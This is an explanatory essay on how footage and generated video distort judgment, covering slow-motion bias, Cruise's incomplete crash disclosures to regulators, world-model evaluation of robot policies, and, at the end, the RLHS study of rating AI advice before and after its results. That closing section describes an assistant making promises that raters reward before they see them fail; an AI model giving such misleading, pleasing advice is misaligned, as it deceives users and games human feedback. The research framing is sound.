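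To estimate the effect on verdicts, the researchers used the responses to simulate 1,000 12-person juries. Chicago Booth Review's *Slow-Motion Video Makes Juries More Likely to Convict* (2016) reports that 39 juries would have begun deliberating with a unanimous vote to convict after seeing the video at normal speed, compared with 150 after seeing it in slow motion.

This nearly fourfold increase corresponds to a smaller change in individual jurors. If each juror independently votes to convict with probability p, all 12 do so with probability p¹². This equals 3.9% when p is about 76% and 15% when p is about 85%, so a rise of around nine percentage points per juror is enough to produce the result. The simulation did not cover the discussion of evidence that real juries have before reaching a verdict.

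The researchers also tried to correct the bias by telling viewers how much time had passed. This weakened the effect, but slow-motion viewers still felt that the gunman had had more time to act. In four more experiments, with 2,737 people, showing the footage at both speeds reduced the bias but didn't eliminate it. Caruso said that seeing both "helps a little". These results fit the account of fast and slow reading, since people could know the right duration and still be influenced by how long the action seemed to take.

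Nobody could establish what the gunman was thinking, so viewers' judgments of his intent could not be checked. The experiments show that playback speed changes those judgments, but not that judgments at normal speed are correct. Slow motion might even reveal a real sign of intent that viewers would otherwise miss. But the viewers' feeling that the gunman had more time was clearly wrong, and it accounted for part of the effect.

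Later research has looked at how viewers estimate an event's original duration. This equals the length of the clip multiplied by the playback speed, so an event that fills eight seconds at quarter speed lasted two. A viewer who mistakes quarter speed for half speed would infer four seconds. In 2025, *From slow motion to time lapse* reported that people misjudge both clip length and playback speed, and perceive slow-motion clips as shorter than clips at normal speed. Viewers may not make this calculation, even unconsciously. *Time and video speed perception*, also from 2025, notes that an earlier study found no correlation between people's estimates of clip length and video speed.

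If slow motion makes fouls look more intentional only because viewers misjudge how long the actions lasted, telling viewers the playback speed should remove the bias. Hüttner, Sperl and Schroeger (2022), in *Slow motion bias*, tested this with videos of basketball fouls, telling only one group how much each video had been slowed. Knowing the speed seemed to make estimates of duration more accurate, and the informed group saw less intent overall. But they still judged fouls as more intentional in slower videos.

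Studies of soccer officials have produced mixed results on whether experience protects against the bias. In *The impact of video speed on the decision-making process of sports officials* (2018), slow motion led referees to choose more severe penalties, especially for high-impact tackles. But *Is the perception of intent by association football officials influenced by video* (2020) found no significant difference between slow motion and normal speed in how intentional elite officials thought a foul was.

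Both results can be right, because a penalty depends on the force and point of contact as well as on intent. A referee who sees in slow motion that a boot hit an ankle may reasonably choose a red card without changing their mind about intent. The 2020 study suggests that slow motion may help officials distinguish moderate offenses from severe ones. Without an independent judgment of each foul, we can't tell whether a harsher penalty is biased or more accurate.

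The effect extends beyond violence to advertising. In the seven studies reported in *The effect of slow motion video on consumer inference*, slow-motion advertisements could make products less appealing because the people enjoying the products seemed to be acting more deliberately and for some outside reward.

### Photographs of streets and landscapes

Photographs are much better substitutes for places. Arthur Stamps, who studies how people perceive buildings and cities, pooled 84 findings covering 6,323 people and 967 environments. Ratings made from still color images had an overall correlation of 0.86 with ratings made on site, compared with 0.83 for moving simulations such as virtual reality. Movement therefore brought no clear benefit, and *Efficient visualization of urban spaces* (2012) concludes from this review that still color images are the most efficient choice.

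The agreement is probably high because a good photograph contains much of what people are judging. Someone rating the appearance of a street can see in the picture the shapes, colors and arrangement of the buildings. The hurricane cone does not show how large the storm will be, and a video does not show what the gunman intended. Viewers have to infer these from what they see, and they tend to use rules from everyday life, where larger shapes are usually larger things and people who act slowly usually have time to think.

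An inference from a picture can still be right, as when an animation agreed with the physical evidence in the falling-body case. The viewer needs a suitable rule or other evidence to check the picture against. The comparison between the two groups of studies is also not controlled, because the hurricane questions had correct answers, whereas an on-site rating of a street is an opinion. A better test would ask the same people to use the same picture to judge both how a scene looks and its cause or likely outcome.

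Stamps's correlations also would not show whether people rated every place a point better in a photograph than on site. Still images leave out sound, which significantly changed people's preferences in experiments with 3D landscape models.

*An Actual Natural Setting Improves Mood Better Than Its Virtual Counterpart* (Browning, Shipley and colleagues, 2020) pooled experiments that measured people's mood before and after they experienced real or simulated nature. Positive feelings increased in the real settings but not in the simulated ones, a difference of 0.87 standard deviations, which is large for psychological research. Negative feelings changed by similar amounts in both. Someone could therefore rate a forest much the same from a photograph as on a visit, but miss the improvement in mood that a visit tends to bring.

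## The crash video Cruise showed to regulators

A clip can mislead people even if every frame is real and plays at normal speed, because someone chooses where it ends. On October 2, 2023, a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM), hit a woman in San Francisco, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet. The next day, Cruise showed journalists a clip that ended before the dragging. Several regulators also had meetings or calls with the company and didn't learn about the dragging from them.

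The fullest account is the law firm Quinn Emanuel's report, which Cruise (2024) filed with a state regulator along with a technical analysis by the engineering firm Exponent. Quinn Emanuel's clients were Cruise and GM, and Cruise paid for Exponent's analysis. The lawyers interviewed Cruise employees but no regulators. Regulators gave their side in their own orders and sworn statements.

### What the car did

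At about 9:29 p.m., the robotaxi and a Nissan with a human driver crossed Market Street side by side on a green light. A woman had entered the crosswalk ahead of them against the signal and paused in the Nissan's lane. The Nissan hit her at about 22 mph without braking, carried her on its hood and roof, and threw her into the robotaxi's path. The Nissan's driver then fled. Exponent reconstructed the sequence from the robotaxi's cameras and sensors:

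| Seconds before (−) or after the robotaxi hit her | Event | Robotaxi's speed |
|---|---|---|
| −2.9 | Nissan hits the woman | 17.6 mph |
| −0.78 | She lands in the robotaxi's lane | 18.4 mph |
| −0.25 | Robotaxi starts to brake and steer | 19.1 mph |
| 0 | Robotaxi hits her | 18.6 mph |
| 1.78 | Robotaxi stops | 0 |
| 1.83 | Robotaxi moves again, dragging her | Up to 7.7 mph |
| 8.8 | Robotaxi stops for good | 0 |

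The first stop lasted about a twentieth of a second and the dragging about seven seconds. A clip showing everything had to continue for almost nine seconds after the robotaxi hit her.

The robotaxi probably could not have avoided hitting her. Exponent calculated that the car would have had to command its brakes by the moment she landed in its lane, and human drivers usually take longer than 0.78 seconds to respond even to a hazard they expect. But Exponent also concluded that an attentive driver would have noticed the impact and not driven on without checking.

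The robotaxi drove on because its software wrongly classified the collision as a side impact. The software estimated the point of impact from its latest tracking of nearby objects. Just before the impact, the relevant lidars (laser distance sensors) could detect only the woman's raised leg, and the software placed her beside the car instead of in front of it. A frontal collision would have triggered an emergency stop, but a side collision triggered a maneuver to pull over in the outermost lane. Although the car was already in that lane, the software did not treat its position as a place to stop because its map had the edge of the lane wrong.

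The software briefly detected the woman's legs under the car but did not track them. The car finally stopped because one rear wheel was turning differently from the others, which the software treated as a malfunction. A wide-angle camera on the left side had her feet and lower legs in view throughout.

### Where the clips ended

Within minutes of the crash, Cruise had a 14-second video that did not include the dragging. Employees made a slowed, 21-second version for the press, which stopped at about the moment the robotaxi reached the woman. They also made a 4-second clip of the Nissan hitting her and a 12-second clip for meetings with officials. The executive who requested the 12-second clip wanted it to show "the person landing in front of us and then cut it there". Quinn Emanuel found no evidence that regulators saw either of these shorter clips.

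The executives who requested the cuts did not yet know about the dragging. They wanted to correct early news reports that blamed the robotaxi and left out the Nissan. The footage was good evidence of which car had hit the woman first, but it did not show what the robotaxi did next.

A 45-second video from nine of the car's cameras did show the dragging, in one of its panes. It was ready at 2:14 a.m., but Cruise's system did not notify anyone until 6:28. By then an engineer had worked out from other data that the car had moved with the woman underneath. He posted this at 3:45 a.m. in a chat channel with 77 employees, and more than 100 people attended a 6 a.m. meeting where it was discussed.

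Senior leaders then considered correcting the company's public statement but decided against it. One employee wrote that they were "leaning towards not sharing unless we're backed into a corner". Well into the afternoon, Cruise's press staff kept showing reporters the 21-second clip and telling them that the car "came to a complete stop immediately after impacting the struck pedestrian". The car had stopped for only a twentieth of a second. From that morning on, Cruise was using a clip it knew left out an important part of the crash. The public apparently first learned of the dragging on October 6, when *Forbes* quoted a local politician.

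### What each audience saw

Cruise's plan for officials was to play the 45-second video and wait for questions. Employees called this letting the video speak for itself.

| Audience on October 3 | Footage | What Cruise said about the dragging |
|---|---|---|
| Press, from the night into the afternoon | 21-second clip | Nothing; said the car had stopped immediately |
| Mayor's office, morning | 45-second video, played twice over a bad connection | Nothing |
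| Federal road safety agency, 10:30 a.m. | 45-second video, interrupted | Nothing |
| California DMV and Highway Patrol, 11:30 a.m. | Disputed | Nothing explicit |
| State utilities commission, about 12:30 p.m. | None; phone call | Nothing |
| City transport, police and fire officials, 3:30 p.m. | 45-second video, played up to six times | Confirmed it when asked |

Notes from Cruise's preparation for its meeting with the federal agency, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), record a company lawyer calling the car's second movement the "Biggest issue candidly". Nobody mentioned that movement to NHTSA. The video kept freezing or going blank, and at least two Cruise employees recalled that the engineer playing it paused after the impact to take questions and never resumed. NHTSA officials ended the meeting by remarking that a video was worth a thousand words, although the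 part showing the dragging had not played.

Cruise sent NHTSA the full video at 1:40 p.m. But the written report it filed an hour later left out the dragging, even though the form called for "pre-crash, crash, and post-crash details". The paralegal who drafted the report told Quinn Emanuel that he had not known about the dragging. A second report, due after ten days, also left it out.

The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) regulates commercial passenger services. The analyst who took Cruise's call stated in a sworn declaration filed with the CPUC (2023) that the caller told her the car had stopped immediately and that he did not offer her any video. The caller told Quinn Emanuel that he offered her the video and she declined. Internal messages from later that month support his account, but they show only what he and his colleagues believed. A second analyst, Dilgassa (2023), declared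 that the full video arrived on October 19, in response to a formal request. In its written answers, Cruise described the attempt to pull over but still did not mention the dragging.

The afternoon meeting with city officials is the best test of whether viewers could understand what happened from the video alone. This time the connection held. A fire official asked whether the car had stopped and then moved again, and asked for a replay. The officials then asked whether the car was moving with the woman underneath it, and Cruise said yes. Two Cruise employees who had never seen the video were also startled to see the car restart.

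Viewers could therefore find the second movement without help if they had a clear picture and several replays, but one viewing might not have been enough. A Cruise executive said she had missed the dragging when she watched the video with the mayor's adviser that morning. She recalled that the adviser noticed the car move again but did not ask about the woman. Viewers had nine panes to watch and had just seen a car hit someone, and Cruise's introduction had directed their attention to the Nissan. They would not have needed to spot the second movement themselves if Cruise had told them, even in one sentence, what happened after the first stop.

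### The dispute over the DMV meeting

The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues permits for driverless cars, said in its *Order of Suspension* (2023) that the footage it saw ended when the robotaxi first stopped, and that Cruise did not disclose any further movement. The DMV learned of that movement from another government agency. A Cruise spokesperson told CalMatters (2023) that the company had shown the DMV "the complete video multiple times". The California Highway Patrol, whose officials were also at the meeting with Cruise, backed the DMV's account.

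Quinn Emanuel concluded that Cruise had probably played the 45-second video, or tried to, but connection problems may well have hidden the dragging. Several Cruise employees recalled that the DMV saw the whole video at least once, and some said officials had looked away in shock. Another employee remembered the meeting as the DMV did. A forensic review of the engineer's computer showed that he had the full video and had shared his screen for more than 20 minutes, but it did not show which file he played.

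The two accounts can probably be reconciled. The meeting's agenda linked to the 12-second clip, which ended before the robotaxi hit the woman, but the DMV described footage that continued to the car's first stop. A full video that froze would fit this description, and the 14-second video might too. Cruise employees also recalled showing the DMV a different recording at an October 13 meeting, where a DMV official objected that it was not the video the DMV had seen before and asked for the nine-camera view. If the employees remembered this correctly, the DMV had probably seen at least part of the 45-second video.

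This would clear Cruise of playing a shortened clip, but not of staying silent. The engineer apologized to a colleague for the "bandwidth issues" just after the meeting, so at least some employees knew the officials might have missed something. Three recalled that someone mentioned a "minimal risk condition", the term for the safe stop a driverless car makes after a problem. No one would have learned from that phrase that a woman was under the car.

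Quinn Emanuel found no proof that employees meant to mislead regulators, and blamed poor leadership and bad judgment. It pointed out that Cruise had sent NHTSA the full video the same day, which would make little sense if the company was hiding it from the DMV. But it also reported secondhand accounts of employees feeling lucky that the DMV had not noticed the dragging. It considered the argument over which video Cruise played irrelevant, because Cruise should have described the dragging either way.

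### Permits, penalties and the end of the robotaxis

On October 24, the DMV suspended Cruise's permits for commercial service and for testing without a driver, saying that the cars were unsafe and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. The first reason would have applied even if Cruise had been completely open, so the suspension does not show how much the missing footage hurt the company.

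In November, Cruise recalled the software in 950 cars and said an update would have kept the car still after the collision. That month it also paused all its US trips, including those with a human supervisor, and its chief executive and chief product officer resigned, according to Autoblog's *GM Cruise could be sanctioned for misleading regulator over dragging pedestrian* (2023). In December, Cruise cut about a quarter of its staff.

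Cruise received three penalties, all for what it had failed to report. It agreed to pay the CPUC $112,500, which Claims Journal (2024) describes as the maximum of $7,500 a day for 15 days of withholding information. NHTSA's *Consent Order*, signed in September 2024, required Cruise to pay $1.5 million for the two incomplete written reports. NHTSA already had the full video when Cruise filed them, but it did not accept the video as a substitute for a written description.

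The third case was criminal. In November 2024, the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California announced in *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation* that Cruise would pay a $500,000 fine. Cruise accepted responsibility for giving NHTSA a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence its investigation. Under a three-year agreement, prosecutors would not pursue the charge if the company met its obligations. The admission is harder on Cruise than Quinn Emanuel's finding about intent, but the charge concerned the written report, not the video calls.

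GM stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024, citing growing competition and the time and money needed to expand. The crash had kept Cruise's driverless cars off the road while rivals continued operating, but GM's explanation suggests that the crash was not the only reason for the decision.

The consent order required Cruise to report regularly on its operations, software updates and traffic violations for at least two years. In 2025, however, NHTSA loosened the rules for the whole industry, giving companies five days instead of one to report serious crashes. More time may help a company that is still gathering facts, but it would not have solved the problem here, because Cruise's engineer had described the second movement to his colleagues almost 11 hours before the company filed its first report.

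### The data that would have settled it

Before its first meeting with officials, Cruise already had the evidence of what the car had done. The car's speed record showed a stop, a restart and a second stop. The left-side camera showed the woman's legs under the car as it moved. A contractor also photographed a trail of blood on the street, and his pictures were in Cruise's incident database by 2:23 a.m. A speed graph next to the left-side video, with both running until the car's final stop, would have shown that someone was under the car and how the car reached its final position. Neither the speed record nor a photograph of that position could show both on its own.

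Cruise's engineers presented a chart of the car's movements to more than 100 colleagues shortly after noon, after the NHTSA and DMV meetings but before the call to the CPUC. Nobody sent the chart to any of the three agencies that day.

Data from the car could not show what the DMV saw on the video call. A recording of the call would have shown it. Sending the DMV the 45-second file before the meeting would also have settled the question, because the upload record would show what the officials had received and when, and they could have replayed the video without relying on the engineer's connection.

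## Robot policies scored in generated video

Robot developers have begun to judge their robots from video of attempts that never happened. A world model generates the video, and a person or another AI model decides whether the robot succeeded at its task. Developers use the results to choose between policies and to look for weaknesses before a real robot moves. In Google DeepMind's large test of this method, policies looked worse in the video than they were. Other world models have a more dangerous fault: they show robots succeeding with movements that fail in reality.

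### Why developers test robots in simulation

A general-purpose robot policy takes instructions in ordinary language and may have to handle objects it has not encountered before. Testing it on real robots is slow because someone has to judge the result and put everything back after each attempt. It also takes at least 800 attempts with each policy to tell one that succeeds 50% of the time from one that succeeds 55% of the time. Some tests are too dangerous to run on real robots. *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* gives the example of testing whether a robot will put plastic on a stove.

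Traditional simulators calculate motion from the laws of physics, and robots that do well in them do not always do well in the real world. In 2020, Abhishek Kadian and colleagues made a virtual copy of a laboratory and tested nine navigation programs in both. Success in the simulation correlated only weakly (0.18) with success on the real robot, largely because the programs had learned to slide along virtual walls. After the researchers changed the simulator's settings, the correlation rose to 0.84. SIMPLER, a 2024 project, made a similar comparison for robot arms, using simulated scenes tuned to match real ones. This tuning takes skill, and making a simulation look like real camera images can take months. Liquids and soft objects are also hard to simulate.

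Instead of calculating the physics, a world model predicts what happens next from what usually happens in the videos it was trained on. The policy receives a photograph of the scene and an instruction and plans its next movements, and the world model generates video of what should follow. The policy then receives the last generated frame in place of a camera image and plans again, and this repeats until the clip ends. Nobody has to build the scene in software, but the world model doesn't calculate whether a grip is tight enough to hold, and a mistake in one frame can carry over into later ones.

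### Google DeepMind's Veo simulator

The Gemini Robotics Team published its test in December 2025, with more than 1,600 trials on real robots for comparison. The researchers further trained Veo 2, Google's video generator, on recordings of robots at work. The model generated four camera views at once, so that something hidden from one camera might be visible to another.

Researchers compared eight versions of a policy for a two-armed robot on five tasks, such as putting grapes into one compartment of a box. The tasks came in 80 combinations of scene and instruction. Objects and backgrounds varied, and some instructions contained typos or were in another language. People marked each eight-second clip as a success or a failure.

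The predicted success rates ranked the eight versions in nearly the right order and rose roughly linearly with the real rates, but they were too low. The team's discussion of limitations suggests this is because the generator makes objects appear from nowhere and has trouble with contact, especially with small objects. If a glitch spoils a clip, viewers who can answer only yes or no will probably record a failure, even if the policy would have succeeded with a real object.

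### Measuring a wrong ranking

Correlation does not show whether a developer would choose the right policy, so the team also reported the mean maximum rank violation (MMRV), a measure used in SIMPLER. Let Rᵢ be the real success rate of policy i. If the simulation puts policies i and j in the wrong order, the violation V(i, j) is the real difference between them, |Rᵢ − Rⱼ|. If the order is right, V(i, j) is 0. For n policies,

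MMRV = (1/n) × Σᵢ maxⱼ V(i, j)

Each policy contributes its worst misranking, and a perfect ranking gives 0. Swapping two policies that are almost equally good adds little, while swapping a good one and a bad one adds a lot. Here is an example with three policies:

| Policy | Real success | Predicted success | Worst misranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.20 (with B) |
| B | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.20 (with A) |
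| C | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0 |

The MMRV is (0.20 + 0.20 + 0) / 3, or 0.13. The correlation between real and predicted success is fairly high, at 0.86, even though every predicted rate is too low and B is wrongly ranked as the best policy. A developer who trusted the simulation would choose a policy that fails 40% of the time over one that fails 20% of the time.

MMRV also limits how much success rate a developer can lose by choosing the top-ranked policy. When two policies are misranked, two of the n terms in the average are each at least as large as the difference between the policies' success rates. Barring ties, the loss is therefore at most n × MMRV / 2. In the example, this limit is 3 × 0.133 / 2 = 0.20, which is exactly what the developer loses. For a given MMRV, the limit rises with the number of policies, so a low MMRV doesn't rule out a large loss when many policies are compared.

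### New objects and dangerous scenes

The Google team also tested situations unlike those in the training data. They edited the starting photograph to add a colored cloth, a small or large soft toy, or an unfamiliar object for the robot to pick up. They then recreated these scenes with real objects and tested five versions of the policy.

For the version that had done best on the ordinary tasks, the video correctly predicted that soft toys would matter least, a new background more and a new object most. Across these changes, the MMRV was 0.06 and the correlation, as reported earlier, was 0.86. The clips also suggested that many failures with new objects happened because the robot went for a more familiar object instead. When told to put a pink brush in a bowl, for example, it went for a banana. The video was less useful for comparing the five versions on new objects, because all of them had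 low success rates.

The team also used generated video to search for unsafe behavior without putting anyone at risk. An AI model selected scenes that contained a hazard and required the robot to consider both the picture and the instruction to act safely. In one clip, the instruction was "Quick, grab the red block!" and the gripper touched a person's hand. In another, the robot closed a laptop without first removing a pair of scissors. When the team set up these scenes with real props, the robot behaved in the same unsafe ways.

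These are examples, so they do not give a false approval rate. Engineers can use a clip that shows danger to decide what to test next, and if the danger is imaginary, they have lost only some time. A clip that looks safe is weaker evidence, because the world model may have failed to predict the harm.

### Success shown for actions that fail

World models can err toward success because the robot recordings they learn from are mostly successful demonstrations. Developers often discard failures or never collect them. A world model trained on many clips of a gripper lifting a cup may therefore show the cup rising even when the planned movement misses it. *MiraBench* (Yang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) calls this optimism bias.

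Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models Dream of Success*, show why ordinary training may not stop a world model from ignoring the robot's movements. If each starting scene in the data appears with only one set of movements, a model can fit every outcome from the scene alone. If the data also include a recording in which different movements fail from a scene where the first set succeeded, a model that ignores movements must give both recordings the same probability of success, p. Its combined error on the pair, by a standard logarithmic measure, is −ln p − ln(1 − p), which is at least 2 ln 2, or about 1.39. A model that uses the movements can bring the error close to zero. The argument shows only that data with one set of movements per scene does not stop models from ignoring movements. It does not prove that existing world models do so.

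Yang and colleagues tested 12 model setups. They started from movements that completed a task and altered each in one of six ways, such as loosening the grip or releasing the object too soon. AI judges then assessed whether the generated clips showed failure. Their verdicts matched expert labels more than 85% of the time on a separate set of samples.

The clips showed failure for between 12.8% and 87.2% of the altered movements, depending on the model. The larger version of DreamDojo, a robot world model, was among the worst at 12.8%, while the smaller version scored 48.7%. Further training the smaller version on recordings from one humanoid robot raised its completion of ordinary tasks from 14% to 92%, but the share of altered movements it showed failing fell from 48.7% to 23.1%. Wan 2.1, a general-purpose video generator, scored best. It completed only 58% of ordinary tasks, so it may have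 shown failure partly because it had trouble showing success.

All these figures assume that the altered movements would have failed. Xu and colleagues used the same six kinds of alteration but carried out the movements. In one set of simulated tasks, 1,196 of 1,680 altered attempts still succeeded, including 53% of those with the strongest alterations. On a real robot arm, a loose grip, an early release and a slipping object each caused failure in all ten attempts, but tilting the wrist never did. Yang and colleagues may have made stronger alterations, but some of the clips they counted as optimistic could still have been correct.

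### Teaching a world model about failure

Xu and colleagues could measure optimism on verified failures. For the simulated tasks, the world model itself, rather than a person, scored each attempt for expected success, and the researchers counted any score above 0.5 as a prediction of success. They then repaired the model with a method they call CureWM, which trains it on altered attempts, both failed and successful, along with the original data. The table compares the repaired model with one that had the same amount of extra training on the original data alone. Both were tested on 484 failures and 1,196 successes, and the precision figures can be calculated from the other rates.

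| Measure | Without repair | With repair |
|---|---|---|
| Failures scored as successes (false approval rate) | 79.6% | 30.2% |
| Successes scored as failures (false rejection rate) | 31.0% | 38.0% |
| AUROC | 0.495 | 0.743 |
| Precision | 68% | 84% |

Without the repair, the model's score did not help separate successful attempts from failed ones. It predicted success for 80% of the failures but only 69% of the successes, and its precision was slightly below the 71% that approving every attempt would give. Three other training runs of the repaired model had false approval rates between 38% and 43%, so the 30% in the table is the best result of four runs.

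The repaired model also rejected seven more successes in every hundred. Most of the increase came from attempts with a tilted wrist, where the false rejection rate rose from 35% to 68%. On another set of ten tasks, the repaired model predicted success for just 2.5% of failures, but only because it predicted failure almost every time, rejecting 99% of successes as well.

The model may have predicted success so often partly because it was trained on most of the original demonstrations, including their successful endings. For the 53 failures based on demonstrations that were not in its training data, the unrepaired model predicted success only 28% of the time. But those failures came from just three demonstrations, so the tasks or the types of failure could also explain the difference.

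Xu and colleagues then repaired a world model that generates video of a real robot arm moving a cup. They measured whether the generated outcome was closer to a recording of the real success or of the real failure. By this measure, the number of failures that looked like successes fell from 27 to 10 out of 30. Three volunteers, who did not know which model had made each clip, also judged 15 of the failures. By majority vote, they saw success in eight clips from an unrepaired model and in none from the repaired one. The automatic measure had counted 13 and six, so it showed the same direction of change but overestimated how often the clips would fool people.

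The kind of failure used for training seems to matter. With equal numbers of each kind, training on altered attempts produced an average gap of 0.124 between the scores of successes and failures, while training on failures from the policy's own attempts produced a gap of 0.014. This fits the argument about paired recordings, since an altered attempt is identical to a success until the moment of the change, but the two sets of failures also differed in other ways. Better predictions did not make the robots more capable. Using the model's scores to choose among several actions brought no clear benefit, and on some household tasks the repaired models controlled the robot worse.

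Running altered attempts on a real robot takes time, so Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *DreamTrue*, instead had people mark defects in generated clips, such as an object rising after the gripper had missed it. They trained a reward model on these marks and used it to train the video generator, much as in RLHF. Three people then inspected clips of 160 altered movements. The share with an implausible interaction between robot and object fell from 48.1% to 6.3%.

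Li and colleagues acknowledge that if something blocks the camera's view, this method may also reward interactions that look right but are physically wrong. The robot hand that appeared to hold a ball is a similar case.

The researchers also tested whether the repaired model estimated success rates better. They used 240 sequences of movements from four policies, covering three simulated tasks at two levels of difficulty. People judged the generated clips, and the researchers compared those judgments with the results in a physics simulator. The repaired model's average error in the success rate was 7.1 percentage points, compared with 12.9 for a baseline. The baseline's results followed the line y = 0.919x + 0.087, where x is the success rate in the simulator and y is the rate in the generated video. On that line, a policy that succeeded 10% of the time appeared to succeed 18% of the time,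 while one that succeeded 90% of the time appeared to succeed 91%. Video that shows failures as successes inflates the scores of weak policies most because they fail more often.

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *GroundedDream*, found the same pattern in two other world models, which overestimated success most for weaker versions of a policy. They repaired one by comparing its video with recordings of the same movements over several consecutive stretches. Using several stretches matters because fingers often hide the moment of contact, and only the lift that follows shows whether the grasp held. A separate AI model scored the clips, and the repair raised the AUROC from 0.712 to 0.849.

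Liu and colleagues then trained policies inside the generated video. On four tasks with a real robot, training in the unrepaired world model raised the success rate by an average of 8 percentage points, while training in the repaired one raised it by 20. An optimistic world model can reward movements that work only in its video, so a policy may spend part of its training learning them.

### Matching success rates, different failures

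To improve a policy, engineers need to know how it fails as well as how often. *WorldFailBench* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether seven world models reproduced this information for five policies on 20 simulated tasks. Two AI models judged whether each clip showed success, and an expert settled the 10% of cases where they disagreed. Two other experts labeled each failure's type and the stage of the task at which it occurred.

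For each task, the researchers calculated how well the generated video matched the simulator's differences between the five policies, then averaged the results. They also ran the simulator twice and compared it with itself, to show how much agreement chance variation would allow. The table gives results for four of the seven models:

| World model | Correlation for success rates | Correlation for stage of failure |
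|---|---|---|
| DW05 | 0.597 | 0.052 |
| GE-Sim 2.0 | 0.260 | −0.004 |
| Ctrl-World | 0.173 | 0.095 |
| DreamDojo | −0.307 | −0.123 |
| Simulator run twice | 0.942 | 0.903 |

DW05 was by far the best of the seven at comparing success rates, but it was almost no help in comparing where policies failed. In a task that required arranging blocks by size, one policy failed to grasp the small block in 66% of simulator attempts and failed while placing a block in 16%. In DreamDojo's video, these figures were 6% and 46%. An engineer who relied on the video would have worked on placing blocks, although the main problem was grasping the small one.

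The world models also confused bad plans, such as reaching for the wrong object, with good plans badly carried out. Their estimates of how often each kind of failure occurred were off by an average of 16 to 34 percentage points, compared with an average difference of 6 points between two runs of the simulator.

Zhang and colleagues then looked for small changes in a scene that make a policy fail. In one case, a policy always managed to adjust a bottle standing at an angle of −60 degrees but never one at −80 degrees. Four of the seven world models predicted that the policy would do better at −80 degrees, one predicted no change, and two predicted a fall of only 20 percentage points. Across 60 such pairs of scenes, 95% of the models' predictions understated the size of the change, so a policy would appear to cope with changes much better in these videos than it actually does.

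No single test of this kind is enough, because a model can handle one change well and another badly. Ctrl-World predicted the direction of the effect correctly 76% of the time when an object's size changed, but only 36% when its orientation changed. GE-Sim 2.0 did better on orientation than on size.

### How a correlation of 0.99 can still be right

These results seem hard to reconcile with *RoboWorld* (Jeon, Ye and colleagues, 2026), which tested eight policies in generated video. Each test began with a photograph from a real-robot evaluation. The policies' overall scores correlated at 0.989 with their scores on RoboArena, a leaderboard based on real trials. The comparison took about 100 hours on one high-end chip.

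OpenAI's GPT-4o scored the 4,186 clips, giving each one 0 to 5 points for progress. Unlike yes-or-no scoring, this gives a policy credit for picking up an object even if the object vanishes before the robot can put it down. GPT-4o looked for such glitches in the view from the robot's wrist, where they were most common, and assessed progress from the fixed cameras.

One reason such a high correlation is possible is that errors on single clips can become harmless when someone compares averages. Suppose a policy's real success rate is s. In the generated video, a share f of its failures look like successes, and a share r of its successes look like failures. These are the false approval and false rejection rates of anyone who believes the video. The predicted success rate is

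(1 − r)s + f(1 − s) = f + (1 − f − r)s

If f and r are the same for every policy, this is a straight line, and real and predicted success are perfectly correlated whenever f and r add up to less than 1, however large the errors. For example, if f is 50% and r is 10%, half of all failures look like successes. Policies that really succeed 20%, 50% and 80% of the time then appear to succeed 58%, 70% and 82% of the time, so they are still ranked correctly.

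The same formula helps explain the other results. Its slope, 1 − f − r, is less than 1 whenever there are errors, so differences between policies or scenes look smaller than they are. Liu and colleagues saw this in optimistic models, and Zhang and colleagues saw it when they changed a scene. Predicted rates fall below real ones if false rejections outnumber false approvals, as they must have in Google's test. In the simulated test by Xu and colleagues, the unrepaired model had an f of 80% and an r of 31%. If these rates held for every policy, the slope would be negative and the model's scores would rank the policies backward.

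Averaging also reduces random errors. Jeon and colleagues had more than 500 clips per policy and found that the correlation rose with the number of trials. They combined results from many tasks into one score, so an overestimate on one task could offset an underestimate on another. Zhang and colleagues compared policies separately on each task, so such errors could not cancel. Errors largely cancelled in *DreamTrue*, where the repaired model's overall success rate was off by only 0.4 percentage points, or about one sequence in 240, although its average error for a single policy on a single task was 7.1 points.

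A high correlation with real-world results is also specific to the combination of world model, judge and policies tested. Scardecchia and Yang (2026), in *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents*, changed how a world model compresses each frame to make the next one easier to predict. This raised the correlation between real-world results and success in the generated clips, as judged by an AI model, by up to 0.45.

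Average success rates in generated video can rank policies wrongly when the video's error rates differ between policies. Suppose policy A succeeds 60% of the time and policy B 50%, and no successes look like failures in the video. If a tenth of A's failures and half of B's look like successes, A will appear to succeed 64% of the time and B 75%. Generating more clips will only make this wrong ranking look more certain.

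This is most likely when one policy moves in ways that the world model has rarely seen. All eight of RoboWorld's policies used the kind of robot its world model had learned from. *Plausible Videos Can Lead to Poor Decisions* (Kim, Santacatterina and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of unfamiliar movements directly. In tasks such as pushing a block to a target, planning software chose between possible movements using outcomes that small world models predicted, such as the distance between block and target. No person judged the clips. The researchers compared the result of the chosen movement with that of the best one available and reported the difference as regret, on a scale where 0 is the best choice and 1 is the average random choice.

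Average regret across four tests was 0.13 when a quarter of the training clips showed something other than the robot's usual movement, and 0.69 when only one clip in 200 did. Among the choices made by any one model, a standard measure of image quality had almost no correlation with regret. In one simulated task, the 22% of choices with the best-quality video were worse than the rest, with a regret of 0.49 against 0.26.

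Kim and colleagues instead propose a test that combines the model's measured error with an estimate of how well the training data cover the movements being compared. In the same task, the 22% of choices that passed the test had a regret of 0.06, compared with 0.38 for the others. When unusual movements were rarest in the data, only 4% passed. In that case, averaging the results of 16 generated clips per movement still left regret above 0.68, while adding 300 recordings of the missing movements reduced it from 0.73 to 0.29.

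## Advice rated before and after its results are known

People can rate an AI system's advice as soon as the conversation ends, but they see the results later. A shopper may be delighted with a recommendation and then find that the new television can't do what the assistant promised. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compares training on two kinds of rating. Raters give foresight feedback right after the conversation, when they can only guess how the advice will turn out. They give hindsight feedback once they have seen a consequence, which may be simulated.

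Lang and colleagues' raters could not see part of what the assistant had done. A rater who judges advice before its results are known can read the whole conversation but does not yet know how the advice will turn out.

### A television for 3D films

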